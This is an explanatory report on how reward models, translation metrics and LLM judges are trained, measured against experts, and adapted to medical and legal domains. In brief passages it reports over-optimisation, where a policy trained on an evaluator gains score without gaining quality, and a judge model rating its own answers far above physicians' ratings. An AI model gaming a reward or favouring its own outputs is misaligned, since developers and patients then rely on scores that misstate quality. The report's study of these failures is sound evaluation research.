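# Adapting Reward Models and Automated Judges to a Narrow Domain: Local Agreement Against Robustness

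## What is a learned evaluator, and what does adapting one to a domain involve?

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or ranks the outputs of other models. Translation companies use learned evaluators to decide which system to release, and AI laboratories use them to decide which of a language model's answers to reinforce in training. They do this mostly because careful human evaluation is slow and expensive, and a team that changes its system every week cannot pay experts to read everything again.

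Suppose a hospital hands out leaflets on how to prepare for a colonoscopy, or when to stop a blood thinner before surgery. One system translates the English leaflets into Polish, and a language model drafts new ones. Together they produce thousands of pages a week, of which a bilingual nurse can check perhaps thirty. The hospital wants every page to get the score the nurse would have given it. It could get that score from a trained metric, a reward model or an automated judge.

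### Trained metrics, reward models and judges

A trained metric is a model of translation quality fitted to human ratings. The best-known example is *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), from the translation company Unbabel. It takes a source sentence, the machine translation and a human reference translation, and a pretrained multilingual encoder turns each into a vector. Products and absolute differences of these vectors show where the translation differs from the other two texts, and a small network maps the result to one number. Training lowers the squared error, (M − h)², where M is the model's score and h is the human rating. If the nurse gives a sentence 80 out of 100 and the model predicts 65, the loss is 225; if it predicts 78, the loss is 4.

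The ratings come in several forms. In direct assessment, a rater gives each translation one overall score. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained annotator marks every error and its severity, and the score is calculated from a count of the errors weighted by severity. Unbabel's version gives a minor error a weight of 1, a major error 5 and a critical error 10.

A reward model learns human preferences, and a laboratory uses its scores to train a language model or to select among that model's outputs. Typically, annotators see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The usual training objective is based on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons that assumes each item has a hidden strength. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),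 where r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the answer the annotator chose. If the scores are 2 and 1, the model gives answer 1 a 73% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chooses it and 1.31 if she chooses answer 2.

This formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, so a reward of 7 means little without another leaflet's score to compare it with. As a result, the scores grew without bound when Tan and Monz (2025) trained a translation metric this way in *ReMedy*, and they had to add a penalty on values outside the range −3 to 3.

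Both fields use both objectives. On the same 0.5-billion-parameter encoder, Tan and Monz's preference-trained *ReMedy* beat a regression-trained COMET by 2.6 points in ranking systems and 0.9 points in ranking single translations. For reward models, *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared both objectives on the same underlying responses and found that regression did much better. That comparison is not perfectly even, because the preference version of the data leaves out pairs that annotators could not tell apart. Both winning methods used information on how much better one output was than the other (*ReMedy* includes the gap between the human ratings in its loss), and that may matter more than the choice of objective. The Bradley-Terry model is an approximation, and Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, survey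 several alternatives that researchers proposed because real preferences may not follow it.

A judge is a language model that evaluates outputs, either from a prompt alone or after fine-tuning for the task. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the process by three components: the model, the input under evaluation, and the context around that input, usually a prompt template. The prompt can ask for a score, a yes or no, a choice between two candidates, or a selection from a list. The hospital might ask the judge to score a leaflet's plain wording from 1 to 5, or to check whether it tells patients when to call an ambulance. A prompted judge needs no ratings from the nurse, because its standards come from its general training and what the hospital writes in the prompt.

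Fine-tuned judges need labelled data. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common training recipes. Developers start with questions that each have two candidate responses and a known correct verdict. They sample explanations and verdicts from a teacher model and sort them by whether the verdict is correct. The judge then trains on the correct samples alone, or on pairs of a correct and an incorrect one.

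### One job, separate literatures

Metrics and reward models serve essentially the same purpose, as Gehrmann argued in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025). Both score the quality of generated text, and their developers want those scores to match expert ratings. Yet the two research communities use different terms for the same methods and run into the same pitfalls separately.

To measure how separate the fields are, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, along with the works they cited, about 10,000 citations per field per year. Gehrmann assigned a cited paper to a field if its title or abstract contained a keyword: "metric" for evaluation metrics; "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy" for reward models; and "judge" for judges. Fewer than 10% of citations crossed between fields. Papers on reward models cited their own field almost 40%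 of the time, while papers on metrics did so 15–20% of the time. To support the same argument, Gehrmann also ran two small experiments that tried each field's tools on the other's benchmarks.

The 10% figure is rough. Gehrmann chose the keywords for precision, accepting that they would miss relevant papers, and warns against reading much into the exact numbers. The evidence on judges is weak, with only 8, 25 and 43 papers in the three most recent years. But the pattern held with samples of 100 and 200 papers, and a separate count of publication venues supports it, so the broad claim looks sound.

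Gehrmann also concedes differences. A metric tends to cover one narrow aspect of quality, under a definition that other organisations can reuse. A reward model for a general assistant has to score almost any kind of output, and it encodes its organisation's policies, such as which requests the assistant should refuse, so it transfers poorly to other organisations. Many reward models also only compare pairs of outputs, while metrics usually give continuous scores. Gehrmann does not want the fields to merge. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, which is a reason to keep several independent measures.

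Machine translation researchers have checked automatic scores against human ones every year since 2007. If the argument is right, a laboratory should be able to learn something from their results about reward models and judges, especially narrow ones like the hospital's.

### Measuring agreement with people

Checking an evaluator against human judgements is called meta-evaluation, and researchers do it at two levels. At segment level, they compare scores for single outputs. At system level, they average each system's scores and compare the resulting rankings. A hospital choosing between two translation suppliers needs an evaluator that agrees with human judgements at system level, but to catch a single leaflet with a wrong dose, it needs one that agrees at segment level.

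An evaluator can be good at ranking translation systems but bad at scoring individual segments. WMT, the annual machine translation conference, runs a shared task that ranks evaluators. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1, prompted without fine-tuning, tied for first place at system level with a score of 0.849. At segment level it ranked eighteenth with 0.489, behind chrF (0.554), an old formula that counts shared character sequences. The organisers were surprised that such simple formulas did so well, and suggested that year's harder and longer source texts as a possible cause.

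The measures themselves are easiest to see on a small invented example. The nurse and an evaluator score five leaflets:

| Leaflet | Nurse | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.82 |
| B | 80 | 0.88 |
| C | 70 | 0.71 |
| D | 60 | 0.52 |
| E | 40 | 0.60 |

Five leaflets make ten pairs. The evaluator orders eight of them as the nurse does and gets two wrong, A against B and D against E. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, here 0.8. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) proposed it for comparing translation systems, arguing that people mostly use metrics to choose between two of them. Kendall's tau subtracts the number of wrong pairs from the number of right ones and divides by the total: (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) show in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of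 Automatic Metrics* that without ties, tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so the two measures carry the same information. Conventions on ties vary, and Rei and colleagues count a tied score as an error.

Pearson correlation depends on distances as well as order. It measures how closely the points would lie to a straight line if the nurse's ratings were plotted against the evaluator's scores, and for the five leaflets it is 0.79. It is sensitive to outliers. Adding a sixth, garbled leaflet that the nurse rates 0 and the evaluator 0.05 raises the correlation to 0.95, although both earlier mistakes are still there. Tau rises too, but only to 0.73. Pearson correlation also ignores a constant offset, so a judge that marks every leaflet ten points too high can still have a correlation of 1. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore adds a second test to a Pearson threshold of 0.80. It computes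 Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, and checks whether the judge's kappa is within one standard deviation of the average between human annotators, 0.801.

Soft pairwise accuracy, a system-level measure, also accounts for confidence in each comparison. For each pair of systems, Thompson and colleagues repeatedly shuffle which system each translation is attributed to. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles in which the score difference is at least as large as the real one. It is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 0.5 for a tie and near 1 if the first system is clearly worse. They compute one p-value from the human ratings and one from the evaluator's scores, and the pair's score is 1 minus the absolute difference between them. Suppose the human p-value is 0.01 and the evaluator's is 0.45. Plain pairwise accuracy scores this pair as 1 because both favor the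 same system, while the soft version scores it as 0.56 because the evaluator's scores barely separate the two. The finer scale also breaks ties between evaluators. On one WMT 2022 test set, 21 metrics had only 11 distinct values of pairwise accuracy but 21 of soft pairwise accuracy.

Each of these numbers depends on which systems the test includes as well as on the evaluator. A translation can fail in adequacy, by changing the meaning, or in fluency, by reading badly. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) measures a test's balance between the two as the variance of the systems' adequacy scores divided by the sum of the adequacy and fluency variances. When the systems differ mostly in adequacy, this ratio is close to 1 and metrics sensitive to meaning rank highest. The ratio varies considerably between WMT datasets. A hospital that worries more about a mistranslated dose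 than a clumsy sentence could therefore pick the wrong metric from a leaderboard whose systems differed mostly in fluency. In-domain agreement, which is any of these measures taken on material like that of the deployment, avoids part of this problem if the hospital also tests on the systems it plans to compare.

### Degrees of adaptation

Adaptation is any change that fits an evaluator to one domain. From the shallowest to the deepest, the options are roughly these:

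1. Changing the prompt. The hospital gives a judge a rubric for patient leaflets or a few leaflets that the nurse has already marked. Software can also search for the best wording, as one WMT25 entry did.
2. Recalibrating the scores. The weights stay frozen, and a small labelled set teaches a simple mapping from the evaluator's raw scores to human ones. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) studies this approach for judges.
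3. Training a small adapter. Developers add a few new weights to the frozen model and train only those.
4. Full fine-tuning. Every weight can change.
5. Building a separate model. Unbabel trained one COMET model on 12,000 rated translations of customer-support chat and another on text from information technology and the life sciences.

Recalibration that keeps scores in the same order cannot correct a pair that the evaluator ordered wrongly, so tau and pairwise accuracy within the recalibrated set do not change. Results for a WMT25 entry that rank-normalised COMET's scores for each language pair are consistent with this. Lavie and colleagues report a segment-level score of 0.539 for both the entry and unmodified COMET, and system-level scores of 0.716 for the entry and 0.709 for COMET. Recalibration can still help the hospital set a sensible threshold for sending a leaflet back to the nurse.

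Retraining can change the order, but *Quantiles, Not Points* notes that a fine-tuned judge needs a new training run whenever the rubric, the domain or the underlying model changes. Retraining can also overwrite what the model learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Rei and colleagues guarded against this even when they built the original COMET. They froze the encoder for the first pass through the data, then trained it at a third of the learning rate used for the new network on top.

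### What the score is for

The same evaluator can measure systems, select outputs or train a policy, the term in reinforcement learning for the model under training. Measurement leaves the outputs unchanged. In selection, the hospital has its model draft eight versions of a leaflet and keeps the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N sampling. An evaluator's agreement with people seems to be a fair guide to how well it selects, at least for general tasks. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between scores on the benchmark and results after best-of-N selection. In training, the evaluator's score becomes the reward, and thousands of small updates push the policy towards text that scores well.

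An evaluator's mistakes have very different effects in these uses. When scores are averaged, an overrated leaflet adds a little noise. Selection favours overrated leaflets, and training teaches the policy to write more of them. One use can also bias another. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers of WMT's translation task warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that re-rank their own candidate translations, because such systems often use metrics similar to those that later grade them. The organisers therefore treated the human ranking as official.

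The evaluator's inputs matter as much as how the hospital uses its score. Singh and colleagues, who study how judges age, split a judge's input into a distribution of questions and a distribution of responses. The questions vary in subject and difficulty, and the responses vary in style, ability and the quirks of the model that wrote them. Either distribution can shift while the other stays fixed. If the hospital opens a cancer ward, the same drafting model starts to write about chemotherapy, so the distribution of questions shifts. If the hospital replaces the drafting model, the leaflets still cover colonoscopies but contain different mistakes, perhaps fewer and harder to spot. For a translation metric, the source text corresponds to the question and the translation to the response.

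An adapted evaluator can become less reliable through domain shift, over-optimisation or drift. Domain shift is a difference between the material an evaluator was fitted to and the material it now scores. For example, a model fitted to leaflets may judge unfamiliar text worse than it did before adaptation. Over-optimisation occurs when a system is trained or selected to score higher on the evaluator, and its scores keep rising after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. Drift is the slow loss of accuracy in an unchanged evaluator as inputs, outputs or the nurse's standards change.

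## Where do general evaluators fall short of experts, and how much does adaptation gain?

Healthcare researchers rarely adapt their judges. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 43 of 49 studies used a judge with no medical specialisation.

General models learn what people prefer largely from lay annotators, while a dietitian or a procurement lawyer checks for things that a lay reader would not notice. A judge with lay preferences will therefore overrate the same kinds of bad answer every time. Averaging over more outputs does not correct this error, but adapting the judge to expert ratings might.

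### What general judges miss

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo each answered 25 questions per field, and GPT-4 and the experts picked the better answer in each pair. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60% and 72%.

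The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the reader a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems, and its explanations mostly repeated details from the answers. It also tended to treat longer answers as clearer, while the psychologists worried that too much information could upset an anxious reader.

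Szymanski and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had learned the preferences of lay people, so they gave the same pairs to ten lay people per field. GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields. Telling GPT-4 to act as a dietitian or psychologist raised its agreement with the experts by four points and lowered its agreement with the lay people by four. These changes fit the theory, but each amounts to a single question out of 25, and GPT-4 is now a very old model.

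*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example from Poland. It tested three language models on the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides public procurement disputes. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment on a case. The official examining committee marked the drafts, and so did GPT-4o, which had the correct legal analysis and criteria from the committee's documents.

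| Author of the draft | Committee, total of 100 | GPT-4o, total of 100 | Committee, legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark is 50, so the committee failed all three drafts and GPT-4o would have passed all three. They nearly agreed on the language of the two better drafts, at 7 and 8 points out of 10. Almost all of their disagreement was about the law. The committee found citations of articles that do not exist and real provisions applied to the wrong point, and it complained that GPT-4.1 had invented a problem not in the case. At first glance, the drafts had looked legally sound even to the committee.

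The sample is tiny, with three drafts and one judge, and stronger judges than GPT-4o existed by then, but the error is too large and too uniform to be noise. GPT-4o also failed to separate the drafts, as its marks spanned 5 points compared with the committee's 29.

Experts also care about exact figures. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, by Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues, studies short entries for daily oil-drilling reports, which a model writes from sensor data. In the paper's example, the generated entry reads like a drilling report but gets all three numbers wrong. It gives a 12½-inch hole and depths of 6,250 to 6,350 feet, while the reference entry gives a 12¼-inch bit and depths of 6,213 to 6,401 feet.

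Benzine and colleagues compared simply asking a judge for a score with giving it eight weighted criteria based on expert annotators' instructions. Only judges with about 70 billion parameters or more kept track of the numbers and terminology. The detailed criteria could make smaller judges' scores worse, because mistakes in applying individual criteria carried into the total. Even large judges' reliability varied a lot with the prompt and with how the scores were added up, which the researchers recommend doing outside the model.

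### Have newer models closed the gap?

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of the dietitian study with 2026 models. In it, 149 physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and a specialised clinical tool, OpenEvidence. Most of the questions were real ones that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, and each physician saw questions from their own specialty. The three general models then judged the same pairs.

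The physicians ranked OpenEvidence first, and the judges mostly did too, but their rankings diverged below first place. Kendall's tau between the judge's ranking and the physicians' averaged 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which rated its own answers far more highly than the physicians did. Combining several judges into a jury gave −0.07. These figures are coarse because four systems make only six pairs, so swapping one pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, and only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed finished it. These limitations cast more doubt on which system won than on the disagreement between the judges and the physicians.

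Omissions seem especially hard for judges to detect. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested whether judges can tell when a reply to a patient leaves out something important. They report AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random complete reply above a random incomplete one, so 0.5 is chance. Across three judges and several prompts, AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete replies, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all replies.

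The judge and the clinician often agreed for different reasons. When both called a reply incomplete, the omissions they identified fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. For one reply about pregnancy, the clinician's verdict was based on a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's was based on missing warnings about conditions such as preeclampsia. A hospital that measured only the verdicts would count this as a success and might then correct the wrong problem.

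One of the judges, OpenBioLLM-70B, had extra biomedical training, and it did no better than a general Llama model of the same size. So medical knowledge alone may not be enough. An evaluator also has to learn which omissions a clinician would mind. (The evidence is weaker on the larger of the two datasets, where GPT-4.1 had applied the physicians' criteria to produce the reference labels.)

Results in law are more mixed. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions to 15 German exam cases and took three for each case, one by an unaided person, one by a person working with AI and one by a model alone. Three blind reviewers marked each of the 45 solutions, and the author of the task added a fourth review. The Pearson correlation between the main automated judge, GPT-5.4-mini, and the average blind mark was 0.76 on the 30 solutions that people wrote, with or without AI,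 and 0.64 on the 15 that models wrote.

They also ran a replacement test, which checks whether the judge could stand in for a human reviewer. It compares the judge with each reviewer in turn on how closely each one's marks match those of the remaining reviewers. The judge wins if the data rule out the reviewer being better by 15 percentage points or more, and it passes if it beats at least half of the reviewers this way. GPT-5.4-mini passed on the human solutions, winning against three of five reviewers, but won against none on the model-written ones.

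With so few solutions per reviewer, a judge could fail this test by chance, but the underlying rate also fell. GPT-5.4-mini came at least as close as the human reviewer 62% of the time on human solutions and 41% on model-written ones. Some of the other judges also scored model-written solutions much too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked them 18 points out of 100 above the reviewers, compared with 7 points for human solutions. GPT-5.4-mini had no such overall bias, but on model-written work it agreed less with reviewers about whether the result was right, whether the solution had spotted the issues and how well it handled doctrine. This is a problem for a laboratory, because its evaluator has to score model-written text.

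Other legal results are much better. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys and three candidate judges marked 341 rubric items drawn from 45 model responses. Cohen's kappa with the attorneys' majority verdict was 0.64 for individual attorneys and 0.71 to 0.73 for the judges. When whole responses were marked pass or fail, GPT-5.4 was slightly below the attorneys, at 86.7% agreement against 87.9%. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 passed the replacement test against three legal experts. The best method there was to take the lowest score from several judges, which suggests that single judges tend to be too lenient, as GPT-4o was in Poland.

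The form of the task probably explains part of this. With a rubric item, the judge only has to decide one specific point that an expert has already chosen as important. Feng's physicians had to weigh whole answers for themselves. The Polish criteria were official, but a single criterion covered all use of legal provisions. Agreement also varies within a field. In *PLawBench* (2026), GPT-5.1's correlation with legal experts was 0.81 for case analysis, 0.71 for drafting documents and only 0.47 for consultations with the public. The case for adaptation is therefore strongest where experts cannot easily write down what they check.

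### Small trained metrics against large general models

Gehrmann's two small experiments compare specialised evaluators with general ones. The first used hard pairs of translations from a multilingual reward-model benchmark, and the evaluator had to pick the translation that people rated higher. The specialist was CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

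| Evaluator | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi, a small old metric, beat much larger models in the last column. But it lost badly in both directions into English, and its average over the four columns is 68, against 72 for GPT-4o. On these numbers, a laboratory could reasonably choose CometKiwi for translating into Chinese, but not out of Chinese.

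The second experiment used SEAHORSE, a large collection of human ratings of summaries. The task was to decide whether the source article supports a summary. On 7,793 test examples, a metric fine-tuned on SEAHORSE's training ratings reached a correlation of 0.59 with the human labels, while the best prompted judge reached 0.50. Even with large reasoning budgets, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the fine-tuned metric. However, Gehrmann notes that quirks in the annotations may have held the judges back, and that other researchers have found that prompted judges do better in similar tests.

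### The ceiling set by expert disagreement

Human raters on SEAHORSE agreed with each other only 73% of the time, which limits how well any evaluator can score against their labels. Suppose each rater gives the right label with probability p, and raters err independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, and p is about 0.84. If each test label comes from one rater, a perfect evaluator would match it about 84% of the time. A score above 73% is therefore not suspicious, but a score well above 84% would be, because the evaluator would have to be predicting the raters' mistakes.

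The best prompted judge matched 73.9% of the labels. By the same arithmetic, it was right about 85% of the time, and two judges that good with independent errors would agree on about 75% of the summaries. The two reasoning models agreed on 89%. Examples that are hard for every judge could explain some of the extra agreement, but the models probably also apply a shared standard that the raters do not. Gehrmann likewise suspects that the models rely on similar features in the text. A laboratory that checks one judge against another will therefore find high agreement whether or not either is right.

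Experts in other fields disagree at least as much. When Feng's physicians rated the same pair on a five-point scale, they came within one point of each other only 74–77% of the time. In *BenGER*, the highest and lowest blind marks for a solution were 24 points apart on average. Nagl and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams. The gap between the highest and lowest grade averaged 6.5 points on an 18-point scale where 4 is a pass. An evaluator fitted to one of those graders could score very well or very badly depending on who marked the test set.

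The main worry about fitted evaluators is that they learn their raters' personal preferences. If the nurse dislikes long sentences, a model trained on her ratings will learn to mark them down, and its agreement with her will rise even though the leaflets it scores highly are no safer. The same could have happened with the SEAHORSE metric, since its training and test ratings come from the same annotation project. Some of its lead over the prompted judges may come from fitting those raters' habits. The hospital could test its own model by having a second nurse, whose ratings were not used in training, rate the test leaflets. If the gain from training is much smaller when measured against her ratings, the model mostly learned the first nurse's preferences.

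### Evaluators built for medicine and law

A model that never sees expert ratings cannot learn one expert's habits. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, trained medical evaluators this way with a method called MedVAL. One model writes a clean output, such as a summary of an X-ray report, and then a damaged version with errors of a chosen severity δ. The scale runs from 0 for harmless to 1 for dangerous. A second model, the validator, estimates the severity of both versions. If its estimates are a for the clean text and b for the damaged one, the example gets the score

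1 − [a² + (b − δ)² + (b − a − δ)²] / 6.

A perfect pair of estimates scores 1. If δ is 0.67 and the validator finds nothing wrong with either version, the score is 0.85. Aali and colleagues fine-tuned evaluators only on examples that scored above a threshold.

Twelve physicians then graded 840 outputs across six tasks. Averaged over ten models, the F1 score for separating safe from unsafe text rose from 66% to 83%. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of real problems caught. For choosing among four risk levels, it rose from 37% to 51%. Three of the six tasks, including translation into Spanish, were absent from training. On outputs that several physicians had graded, the method was statistically no worse than a single expert.

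This is the best evidence here that adaptation can bring an evaluator closer to experts, but it has two weaknesses. First, GPT-4o, the strongest proprietary model, gained only 8%, so today's much stronger models may gain little. Second, although physicians supplied the labels, the researchers deliberately added the same kinds of errors to the test outputs as to the training outputs, and natural mistakes may be harder to spot.

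In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that strong general models were the most robust evaluators on human-verified legal preferences, and that existing fine-tuned reward models transferred less reliably. This leaves open whether a reward model trained on legal material would do better. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built such models and report gains of up to 25.6 percentage points on a separate benchmark, also called LegalRewardBench. Their benchmark tests whether the evaluator prefers answers supported by the retrieved documents, and prefers refusals when the documents do not contain the answer.

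The 25.6-point gain is in agreement with a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, rather than with lawyers. The model labelled the responses for both training and testing, and all 1,220 preference pairs derive from the same 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Franzone and colleagues checked the labels with other language models, which preserved 95% of the preferences in the test set, but the SEAHORSE results suggest that this is weak evidence that the labels are right.

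Length was another problem. Many language models score a response by adding up the log-probabilities of its words, and each extra word lowers the total, so the scoring favours short answers. Because refusals are usually short, an evaluator can seem to recognise proper refusals when it is only favouring short responses. Franzone and colleagues had to balance the lengths in their training data and average over length when scoring, and the balancing substantially improved results.

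Their evidence of transfer is more persuasive. Models trained mainly on the Victorian material also improved on outside tests of American law, by 16.2 points on one about housing statutes. Training on general preference pairs, with no legal material, also improved scores on the legal benchmark. Part of what looks like legal expertise is probably the more general skill of checking an answer against the documents provided, which a laboratory could teach without adapting its evaluator to law.

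## Do translation metrics trained on human ratings hold up in unfamiliar domains?

In 2022, the organisers of WMT's evaluation task wrote that trained metrics were "not only better, but also robust to different domains". If that holds in general, the hospital can use COMET on its leaflets without adapting it.

Trained metrics may have looked robust only because the test resembled their training data. Most of the human ratings behind them come from earlier rounds of WMT, which often reuses the same kinds of text, such as news, from year to year. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested this on biomedical text in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* and found that the trained metrics lost much of their advantage.

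### The biomedical test

The translations came from 21 entries to WMT's 2021 biomedical task, in which systems translated the abstracts of research papers. The existing reference translations were of doubtful quality because non-native speakers or machines might have written them. Zouhar and colleagues therefore paid professionals to translate the abstracts again, had other linguists mark errors in the new references, and had a further set of translators fix them. Then 46 linguists with biomedical experience marked the systems' errors under MQM. This produced about 25,000 rated segments in 11 translation directions, while most public MQM data covers only a few language pairs.

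To measure how unfamiliar the biomedical text was, they divided the number of words that two domains share by the size of the smaller vocabulary. Biomedical text averaged 0.44, the lowest of the five domains they compared, though news was close at 0.49. Conversation averaged 0.58. An evaluator also has to find rarer and more serious errors in biomedical text than in the WMT data. Of the biomedical segments, 72% had no errors, against 45% at WMT, but 52% of the marked errors were major or critical, against 26% at WMT.

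Raw correlations also depend on which translations a test includes, so Zouhar and colleagues compared the two domains by how far each metric's Kendall's tau exceeded the average for three old formulas. These were chrF, BLEU (which counts word sequences shared with the reference) and TER (which counts the edits needed to turn the translation into the reference). Nobody has fitted these formulas to any domain, so the researchers assumed that a change of domain would not affect them. The table averages their published segment-level scores by type of metric.

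| Type of metric | Tau, WMT | Tau, biomedical | Lead over formulas, WMT | Lead over formulas, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String formulas (BLEU, chrF, TER) | 0.142 | 0.168 | – | – |
| Neural, not trained on ratings (BERTScore, two versions of Prism) | 0.184 | 0.245 | 0.043 | 0.077 |
| Trained on ratings (five versions of COMET, UniTE, BLEURT) | 0.286 | 0.220 | 0.145 | 0.051 |
| Prompted language model (two versions of GEMBA) | 0.251 | 0.166 | 0.109 | −0.002 |

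The trained metrics lost about two thirds of their lead. The neural metrics that had never used human ratings increased their lead, and on biomedical text they were better on average than the trained ones. GEMBA's lead disappeared, but GEMBA relied on an early closed model whose training data is unknown, so this result is poor evidence about current judges.

Individual metrics varied widely around these averages. BLEURT fell to 0.100, well below the average of the string formulas, while one version of COMET scored 0.284, the highest of any metric on biomedical text. A hospital choosing an off-the-shelf metric in 2024 would still have been right to pick COMET, but it would have gained much less over the alternatives than WMT's rankings suggested.

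### How neutral is the baseline?

The finding assumes that domain does not affect the string formulas, but BLEU's correlation rose from 0.134 on WMT text to 0.213 on biomedical text, while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100. How much of their lead the trained metrics lose therefore depends on which formula they are compared with. Their average lead falls from 0.152 to 0.007 against BLEU alone, but only from 0.146 to 0.120 against TER alone.

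Reference quality is another possible problem. In the WMT25 results, Lavie and colleagues found that system-level scores for chrF, BLEU and similar metrics were about 0.15 lower for language pairs with mediocre references than for pairs with excellent ones, while COMET's score was only 0.04 lower. Zouhar and colleagues prepared their biomedical references carefully, which could have raised the baseline in that domain and made the trained metrics look worse by comparison.

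However, some of the metrics use no reference. The reference-free version of Prism, which is not trained on ratings, rose from 0.121 on WMT text to 0.267 on biomedical text, while the reference-free version of COMET fell from 0.294 to 0.205. Better references cannot explain that difference. This compares only one metric of each type, but it makes the main finding considerably more believable.

### Why the trained metrics lost ground

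One suspect was catastrophic forgetting. COMET starts from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, and its developers train it first on direct-assessment ratings and then on MQM ratings. Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET with zero to eight passes through each set of ratings and tested the results:

| Training on WMT ratings | Tau, WMT | Tau, biomedical |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.071 |
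| One pass of direct assessment | 0.324 | 0.282 |
| The same, then one pass of MQM | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| The same, then eight passes of MQM | 0.323 | 0.270 |

COMET's correlation on biomedical text rose at once and then stayed nearly flat. Forgetting would have produced an early peak followed by a steep fall, so the researchers concluded that COMET is a weak biomedical metric at every stage of its training. But one pass through ratings of general text quadrupled that correlation, so most of what COMET learned about translation errors carried over.

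Another possible explanation was that XLM-RoBERTa had been trained on too little medical text. The researchers trained it further on biomedical text, including research papers and medical corpora, and rebuilt two metrics on it. BERTScore, which compares the model's word vectors for the translation and the reference, improved, but COMET did not. Since both metrics share the same base model, COMET's failure to improve must come from its training on ratings. Similarly, in the earlier result, a judge with extra biomedical training was no better than a general model at detecting omissions. If the hospital trained COMET's base model on ten years of old leaflets, the metric would probably not improve much.

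Ratings from the domain helped. Without any, COMET's biomedical correlation was 0.287. It rose to 0.313 with 1,000 biomedical judgements and to 0.328 with 6,000 (averages over eight training runs), so the first sixth of the data brought over 60% of the gain. The improvement also shows that COMET can learn from biomedical ratings without a change to its design.

The hospital could collect a thousand ratings in under a month if the nurse checks thirty pages a week and each page has ten sentences. She would have to mark individual errors and their severity, though, which takes longer than reading.

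Some of the gain may not be real improvement. The training and test ratings cover the same translation systems and come from the same annotators, two to four per language pair. COMET could therefore have learned these annotators' preferences, as the summary metric in the previous section may have. The researchers rescaled each annotator's scores to a common mean and spread, which removes differences in harshness but not differences in what each person counts as an error.

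The study also covers only one unfamiliar domain. It tested single sentences and included too few systems to compare metrics at system level. *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Tilburg (Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami, 2026), supports the general point for reference-free metrics. It argues that these metrics are especially vulnerable to a change of domain because expert ratings are so scarce, and reports that they benefit significantly from training on the target domain.

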